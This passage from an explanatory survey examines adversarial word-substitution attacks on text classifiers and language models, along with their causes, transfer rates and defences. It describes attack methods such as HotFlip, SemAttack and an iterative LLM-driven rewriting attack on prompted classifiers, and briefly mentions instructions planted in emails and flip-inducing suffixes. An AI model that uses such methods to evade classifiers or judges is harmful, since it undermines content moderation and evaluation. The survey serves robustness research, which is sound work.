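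The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could neither measure nor control superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. But according to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues used a different estimate and found that the number of features can rise as robustness improves. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

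None of these experiments used a text classifier, and the survey's discussion of adversarial examples cites none that did, so the results may not carry over directly. BERT's final vector has 768 entries and a star-rating classifier has only five labels, so the labels have room to avoid overlapping, though they may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found that when they trained an image transformer without a narrow layer using stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the network used fewer dimensions and attacks on it followed the overlaps more closely. In text, an attacker also can't raise 100 features by small chosen amounts, because the substituted word determines which features change and by how much.

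### Gaps in the training data

In regions with few training examples, many different boundaries fit the data equally well, and which one a model learns may depend on chance. An edit that makes a text unusual can move it into such a region. *Less is More* (2023) reports that word-level attacks tend to lower a text's n-gram frequency, a measure of how common its sequences of n words are. An edit can do this without using a rare word, since two common words can form a rare pair. In one SemAttack example, changing "I got ups to pick up my parcel" to "I hot ups to pick up my parcel" moved BERT's rating from one star to five.

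As with rare words, this tendency doesn't establish a cause, because random substitutions probably produce rarer sequences too but flip few labels.

Crawford and colleagues found more direct evidence of irregular boundaries in image classifiers. They applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Of the images designed to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their original label, so the wrong label covered only a small pocket around each image. Ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. The experiment links the pockets to a sharply curved loss, but it doesn't show that a lack of training data created them.

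### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Will other models fail on the same inputs? | What will retraining on adversarial examples do? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive cues | Yes, if they learned from similar data | Make the model give up some useful cues, which may cost accuracy |
| Interference | Yes, if they arrange their features alike | Reduce or rearrange the overlaps, which may leave room for fewer features |
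| Irregular boundary | Mostly not | Smooth the boundary near the added examples, at little cost |

Stevinson and colleagues tested the prediction about interference by changing which classes' evidence tended to appear together. When the classes were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the classes came in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class had fixed neighbours, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. But correlations in the data would also give two models the same cues to learn. Shared failures are therefore evidence against purely random irregularities, but they don't show whether cues or interference are responsible.

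### Do SemAttack's examples transfer?

Wang and colleagues tested whether Yelp reviews altered to fool one model also fooled another. In untargeted attacks, reviews altered to fool the LSTM also fooled BERT 79.8% of the time, while reviews altered to fool BERT fooled the LSTM only 31.0% of the time. They concluded that the LSTM is more robust and that examples from a more robust model transfer better.

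The 31.0% transfer rate may include little real transfer, because the LSTM mislabels 29.5% of unedited reviews and the rate may count reviews it already got wrong. Targeted attacks are better evidence because they succeed only if the predicted rating is at the far end of the scale, which probably rarely happens by accident. The next table compares them. The shares of changed words come from the direct attacks, and the shares for the transferred reviews were presumably similar.

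| Targeted attack | Altered for the LSTM: words changed (%) | Fooled BERT (%) | Altered for BERT: words changed (%) | Fooled the LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | 29.2 | 70.0 | 10.2 | 30.9 |
| TextFooler | 28.0 | 42.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 3.7 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 17.6 |

The asymmetry may depend more on the size of the edits than on the models. SemAttack changed about three times as many words for the LSTM as for BERT, and the LSTM's examples transferred more often. BERT-Attack did the reverse, changing about three times as many words for BERT, whose examples then transferred more often. TextFooler is an exception because it changed slightly fewer words for the LSTM, but the LSTM's examples still transferred more often. However, it had fooled the LSTM on only 5.7% of reviews, and these may have been unusually easy to flip.

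Interference alone doesn't predict an asymmetry, because the similarity between two models' feature arrangements is the same in both directions. An asymmetry could arise if the LSTM used only some of the cues that BERT uses. Edits that fool the LSTM would then usually fool BERT, but many edits that fool BERT would leave the LSTM's label unchanged. An irregular boundary could also produce an asymmetry, since a small edit may reach a pocket that only BERT has, while a large edit changes patterns that both models use. Crawford and colleagues found the same relation between edit size and transfer in images. Comparing edits of equal size would help separate these explanations.

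Wang and colleagues tested DeBERTa-XXLarge, a much larger relative of BERT, on SNLI examples edited to fool BERT. DeBERTa-XXLarge labels 93.1% of unedited pairs correctly, but the edited examples fooled it 80.6% to 90.5% of the time, depending on the candidate set. These rates are too high to be explained by ordinary errors, and random quirks of BERT's boundary can't easily explain them either. The smaller DeBERTa-Large had similar rates of 80.3% to 88.1%, so size offered no clear protection.

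Nobody checked whether these SNLI edits preserved the correct label, so the results are good evidence that the two models respond alike but weaker evidence that they share errors.

### Retraining as an experiment

FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that shifts word embeddings slightly to raise the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the shifted points. When Wang and colleagues tested a FreeLB model on the SNLI examples made for BERT, SemAttack's success rate was 63.2% to 71.4%. This is lower than for DeBERTa, but they didn't report results for the same model without FreeLB, so we can't tell how much FreeLB helped.

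*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares defended and undefended BERT models on IMDB reviews. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 10.3% without a defence, 29.0% with FreeLB and 45.3% with a later version, FreeLB++. All three models scored between 92% and 94% on unedited reviews.

Bouri and Saoud's own defence doesn't train on adversarial examples. It calculates a growth bound for each pair of an input number and an output number, which is the fastest that the output can change as the input changes. If Mᵢⱼ is the bound for output i and input j, and each input moves by δⱼ, output i can change by at most

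Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

In the earlier linear example, with m = 3a + 4b − 5, the bounds are 3 and 4, so moving a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 can change the margin by at most 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. Training adds the sum of all the bounds to the usual loss, which pushes the model to react less to every change in its input.

With this defence, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6%, compared with 92.1% on unedited reviews. Part of the gain may come from a different architecture, because the defended model appears to be a smaller network that takes BERT's vectors as input. S4, another kind of sequence network, had an accuracy of only 52.6% under TextFooler after the same kind of training. Smaller bounds alone don't move the boundary away from a text, because later layers can scale the outputs back up.

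SP-Defense, from Xu and colleagues, retrains a classifier on texts with one word replaced, each with its original label. It chooses the replacement in three ways:

- It uses HotFlip's score to find the word and position that should most reduce the probability of the correct label.
- It puts a random word in a random position.
- It inserts a word that is much more common in texts with a different label. A business item might get a word typical of technology news, for example, but keep the label Business.

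Half of each training batch uses the first method, and the rest is a mix of the other two methods and unedited texts. The table shows how often SP-Attack could still flip a label by changing one word. A2T is an older form of adversarial training for text, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model and dataset | No defence (%) | Random words (%) | A2T (%) | SP-Defense (%) | Accuracy before and after SP-Defense (%) |
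|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 | 93.7 / 94.3 |
| BERT, film reviews | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 87.7 / 87.5 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 89.9 | 69.5 | 64.8 | 43.1 | 94.0 / 94.3 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 73.2 | 92.2 | 88.8 | 73.4 | 85.9 / 85.1 |

SP-Defense helped BERT on both datasets with almost no loss of accuracy, and did much better than training with random words alone. It also made older attacks that can change several words less successful in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the benefit extends beyond the exact edits used in training. But it didn't help DistilBERT on film reviews, where the other two defences made single-word attacks more successful.

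### Does the model stop using the cue?

A lower success rate could mean that a model no longer uses "online" as a sign of technology news, or that it still does but now needs more evidence to change its label. Xu and colleagues' robustness measure ρ may help distinguish these explanations, because they estimated it for both training and test texts. The table shows ρ converted into the share of text-word pairs for which putting the word in at least one position flips BERT's label.

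| Dataset | Training texts: before / after (%) | Test texts: before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.5 / 2.6 | 9.9 / 5.9 |
| Film reviews | 13.6 / 0.2 | 22.8 / 16.9 |

On film reviews, retraining removed nearly all the flips in the training texts but only about a quarter of those in the test texts. If BERT had stopped using certain words as cues, those words should have lost their effect on new reviews too. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from moving the boundary away from the specific training texts. Longer training on the same texts probably contributed.

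In image classifiers, training can make failures specific to one network rarer without making patterns shared by several networks harder to manipulate. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest change that altered these shared patterns. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.013 for ordinary networks and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training therefore made the shared patterns harder to manipulate, but it also reduced accuracy on unedited images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, made failures specific to one network much rarer but left the smallest change to shared patterns at 0.013.

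SP-Defense's small effect on accuracy looks more like the second result, but this is only weak evidence that BERT kept its cues. News items contain many words that point to the same topic, so a model could stop relying on "online" and lose little accuracy. SP-Defense's third kind of replacement is meant to weaken such associations, but the overall success rates don't separate its effect from that of the others. A more direct test would be to insert "online" into new business reports and compare its effect on the margin with that of other words, both before and after retraining.

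Retraining can also make a model ignore changes that matter. SP-Defense keeps the original label for every edited text, even if the edit replaced the only word that showed the reviewer's opinion. Contrast sets would reveal this problem, but accuracy on unedited texts wouldn't. The attack success rate would fall, which would look like an improvement.

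## Whether the findings hold for large language models

The classic substitution attacks targeted small networks trained for a single task. Today a large language model often does the labelling, guided only by a prompt. It still has a decision boundary, but the margin takes a different form, and changing the prompt can move the boundary.

### The boundary of a prompted model

Suppose a user asks a model to answer "positive" or "negative" about a review. Only two of the tokens that the model scores name a label, so if the current label is positive, the margin is the difference between their scores:

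m = z(positive) − z(negative)

For any two labels, the margin m is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "positive" has a probability of 60% and "negative" 15%, m is log 4, or about 1.39. The other 25% belongs to tokens that name neither label, such as "The" at the start of a full sentence.

Replacing a word in the review moves only that text towards or away from the boundary, but rewording the instructions can move the boundary for every review.

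Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and they usually choose its words partly at random. The score of the answer token then depends on that reasoning. Each text therefore has a probability of getting each label, and near the boundary the label can change between runs even when the text stays the same.

Closed models also provide no gradients, so an outsider has to attack a substitute model or judge each edit by the answers alone.

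### Maps of the boundary

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew the decision boundaries of prompted models on tasks simple enough to plot. Each input was a pair of numbers, written as text, and belonged to one of two classes. The prompt listed up to 256 labelled points, followed by a new point to classify. They queried the model on every point of a 50 by 50 grid, 2,500 queries in all, and mapped the labels it gave.

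The maps were irregular even when a straight line separated the classes. With 128 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters produced fragmented regions, whereas a standard classifier produced a smooth boundary. Adding examples raised accuracy on new points but left the regions fragmented, and larger models' maps were not clearly smoother.

Shuffling the 32 examples in the prompt also moved Llama-3-8B's decision boundary, and swapping the arbitrary class names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights at lower precision changed its predicted labels mainly where the two classes were almost equally probable.

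These maps are weak evidence about word substitutions. Neighbouring points on the grid can be written with quite different digit tokens, so they may not be close in embedding space. The models are also several generations old and had little practice at the task. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a Llama model on 1,000 artificial classification tasks made its boundaries on new tasks smoother, as long as the training adjusted the embeddings or attention layers and not just the output layer.

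*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) found a similarly uneven boundary in a version of Phi-3 tuned for tables, partly resembling that of a method that copies the label of the nearest known example. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) objects that such studies use specially designed toy tasks, and proposes an approximation for models that generate text freely. *In-context classification* (2026) proves that a simplified attention model reaches the best possible score for each input as the prompt and the training data both grow, so learning from examples in a prompt does not inevitably produce uneven boundaries. But none of these results establishes where a current model's boundary lies between two reviews that differ by one word.

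### Synonyms and syntax in benchmark questions

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, on reworded questions. They used three benchmarks: MMLU (15,858 multiple-choice questions), SQuAD (1,000 of its questions) and AMEGA (open questions about 20 clinical cases, with each case scored out of 50 points).

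For the synonym edits, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each question, with instructions to preserve its meaning and technical terms. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. For the syntax edits, a parser identified the parts of each sentence and the possible changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. Llama then made one of those changes. The table shows the average drop in score. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

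| Benchmark | Measure | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | accuracy (%) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | F1 (%) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms caused a statistically significant drop in MMLU scores for 22 of the 23 models. Changing the syntax had mixed effects. Five models scored slightly higher on AMEGA afterwards, but on SQuAD the smallest Gemma models gave fewer exactly correct answers after syntax changes than after synonym changes.

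Larger models were not consistently more robust. They lost fewer points than smaller models on SQuAD and AMEGA but more on MMLU, where the correlation between the logarithm of model size and the drop in score was 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because weak models start with low scores that can't fall much further. For example, Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original MMLU questions, about the same as guessing among four options.

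Dividing each drop by the model's lead over random guessing gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters lost 21%, 21% and 17% of their lead. Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters lost 24%, 16% and 16%, and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion lost 18%, 19% and 18%. Greater size therefore helped somewhat in the Llama and Qwen3 families but not in Gemma 3.

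Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. They didn't choose their edits for causing errors, whereas an attack can involve trying hundreds of edits and reporting only the one that worked. The average drop they found over thousands of questions therefore can't come from such selection. It shows that ordinary rewording matters across inputs, but not how much damage the worst rewording could do.

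However, an edit can be bad even if nobody selected it. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student would lose a clue too. Without people's scores on the rewritten questions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from reliance on surface features and how much from worse questions.

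Most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points on MMLU, and their ranking barely changed. We would expect this if the rewriting had made some questions harder for every model, but also if the models had all learned to depend on the same familiar phrases.

The comparison between synonym and syntax edits is also uneven. A synonym edit could replace words throughout a question and its four options, whereas a syntax edit rearranged a clause and kept the words. Synonym edits may have caused the larger drop partly because they changed more of the text. Because they could replace many words at once, they are also not single-token substitutions.

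### Typos and a 2026 model

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with random typos in 10% of the words. When each typo replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, average accuracy over four question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell more, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping adjacent letters reduced accuracy less in both modes.

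These edits usually split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, so they are not token substitutions either. Adding fillers such as "um" hardly affected the smaller models in the study, which suggests that the extra length was not the problem. But a typo can also remove information. Most of the failures on school mathematics problems came from damaged numbers, which a reader can't always work out from the rest of the question. The results show that current models are sensitive to spelling, but not that they would respond the same way to a correctly spelled synonym.

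### Attacks on prompted classifiers

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as prompted classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, assigns four roles to language models:

1. One explains why the target gave the text its label.
2. Another turns the explanation into instructions for avoiding that label.
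3. A third rewrites the text according to the instructions.
4. A fourth scores how similar the result is to the original.

If the label stays the same or the similarity is too low, the attack revises its instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The table compares its success rate with that of PromptAttack, an older method in which a model follows fixed instructions to add typos, substitute synonyms or paraphrase.

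| Dataset | Llama-3-70B: Dynamic Deceptor (%) | Llama-3-70B: PromptAttack (%) | GPT-4o: Dynamic Deceptor (%) | GPT-4o: PromptAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 1.1 | 96.8 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Fake news (LIAR) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 | 1.2 |
| Text-message spam | 63.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Other spam | 61.3 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 |

Only PromptAttack includes word substitutions, and it almost always failed. Both models were therefore stable under simple edits made without feedback from the target model. This doesn't rule out word substitutions that would flip the labels, because PromptAttack, unlike SemAttack and TextFooler, doesn't use the target's outputs to refine its edits.

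Dynamic Deceptor rewrites whole texts, and many of its successes may not be classifier errors. Sultana and colleagues inspected the results and found that rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive and that rewritten spam often lacked its suspicious links and phone numbers. A message without a link or a number may no longer be spam. The rewritten texts also evaded other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. Sultana and colleagues present this as evidence of strong transfer, but the rates could also be high because the rewriting made the texts harmless.

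### Token swaps in scoring models

Some models derived from large language models give each text a score instead of a label. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker puts the best matches in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers during training. For these models, a flip is a change in the order of two texts, so the margin is the score of the better one minus the score of the worse one.

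Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked all three kinds. They edited irrelevant passages until one ranked first, or edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. They used two substitution attacks: one chose replacement tokens with HotFlip's gradient score, and the other used words or tokens that a masked language model predicted from the context. The search ran for up to 512 steps, testing 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best 16.

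The table shows the results before and after adversarial training that combined several kinds of altered text. A failed attack counts as 512 steps in the averages.

| Model | Source of replacements | Success before / after (%) | Average steps before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | HotFlip | 100 / 100 | 16 / 24 |
| Retriever | masked model | 100 / 100 | 34 / 44 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 97.9 / 94.5 | 62 / 151 |
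| Reranker | masked model | 93.8 / 92.4 | 88 / 116 |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 95.3 / 64.7 | 94 / 272 |
| Reward model | masked model | 99.3 / 97.0 | 49 / 83 |

Training made the attacks slower much more often than it made them fail. Successful HotFlip attacks against the reward model took an average of about 73 steps before training and 141 after it. Tamber and colleagues also show that a smaller step limit makes models look more robust than they are, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from PromptAttack's failures.

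The attacks usually needed dozens of steps, so they show that a long search can reverse a ranking, but not that one or two substitutions can. The search could also make an irrelevant passage partly relevant by inserting words from the query, and the success rates include no human check for this. The three models were also small. The retriever was a version of BERT, the reranker had 0.6 billion parameters and the reward model had 3 billion. All three had been fine-tuned, so the results don't carry over directly to a large prompted model.

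### Rewording a judge's instructions

Developers often prompt a language model to judge other models' answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers fixed and reworded the judge's instructions. It tested five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B and Kimi-K2.5, with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. The paraphrases reword whole instructions rather than substitute individual tokens, and they test whether the judge's decision boundary moves when the answers stay the same.

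The study measures agreement with Fleiss' κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two sets of yes-or-no judgements agree 90% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If nearly all the answers are "yes" and chance agreement is 82%, κ is only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

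When the judges saw the same prompt five times, with random sampling almost switched off, κ was 0.89. With reworded prompts, κ averaged 0.40 over eight kinds of judgement, and the paper's overall figure is 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions had a κ of 0.80. The effect of rewording varied widely. Kimi-K2.5 had a κ of 0.90 when it judged whether answers followed from the evidence, so rewording made almost no difference to those judgements.

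Some of the paraphrases may have changed the task slightly. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response that makes sense only after a second reading could be understandable but not easy to comprehend. People rated the equivalence of the prompt pairs at 76 out of 100, which is high but allows for such cases. Still, the human judges faced the same differences in wording and agreed much more.

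### Separating wording from chance

Subasic and colleagues also repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, and κ fell to 0.39. Random sampling alone can thus produce about as much disagreement as rewording did with sampling almost off. A study that runs each wording once under ordinary settings can't separate the effect of rewording from that of random sampling.

The problem is worse for attacks, because they try many edits. Suppose a model labels a text correctly in 99% of runs and no edit changes that rate. An attack that tests 100 edited versions once each will produce at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A flip is evidence about wording only if it recurs when the model labels the original and the edited text several times each.

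*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in the strongest models available in November 2026. The benchmark has 544 easy questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, the probability of answering all four questions in a family correctly in four runs of each.

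If a model answers question j correctly cⱼ times out of six, the probability that four of those runs, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

A family's score is the product of the factors for its four questions. Six correct answers on a question give a factor of 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15 and fewer give 0. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

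Comparing the two measures shows that the errors cluster on particular questions. The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try. If every error were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 60%. If a model always got a given question right or always got it wrong, the chance of answering all four correctly every time would be about 88%, which is close to the actual figure of 85.8%.

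Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model missed in all six runs, and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed almost no random variation at its highest reasoning effort. It had a 97.9% chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times. At low effort, the figures were 97.9% and 90.7%. More reasoning made the model's answers more consistent but did not raise the share of questions it could solve at least once in four tries.

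Something other than wording may have caused the misses on particular questions. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture, which may also change the correct answer. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and on families without images the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models missed the same question but rarely missed the other three. That question was probably harder in substance, since a quirk of one model's decision boundary would not recur in 14 others.

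The benchmark also overstates how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. Most of the 18 models, however, came out after they had finished collecting questions. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they were not given the variants or repeated trials, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

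In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either gave the familiar answer to a well-known riddle even though a key detail was changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors resemble the failures that contrast sets reveal.

### What nobody has yet tested

Research on token substitutions still relies largely on older or small models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new word-substitution attack, but its examples come from BERT and a small convolutional network. Chan and colleagues compared HotFlip with random tokens only on GPT-2 and small Qwen2.5 models.

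*PivotAttack* (2026) comes closer. It searches for groups of words that together keep a prediction from changing, then alters them, using only the label the target model returns. It reports higher success rates with fewer queries than earlier attacks of this kind, on both large language models and older classifiers. But it appeared in March 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and the other leading models in Kelly and colleagues' comparison.

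*FlipJev* (2026) studied Jev, a model that answers fixed questions about a text, such as whether a news item is about sport. Instructions planted in emails never produced a consistent flip in Jev's answers in 10,240 paired tests, with each input queried ten times. But a search found suffixes that flip answers across inputs. Suffixes add text instead of replacing it, so they are closer to universal triggers than to SemAttack's edits.

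No published study appears to have tested the strongest current models by replacing single words in correctly labelled texts, comparing chosen words with random ones in the same positions, repeating every query and having people label the edited texts. Such a test could be run on closed models, because it needs only their answers, but it would be expensive. Trying 50 replacements for each word of a 40-word news item, with ten runs per version, would take 20,000 queries.
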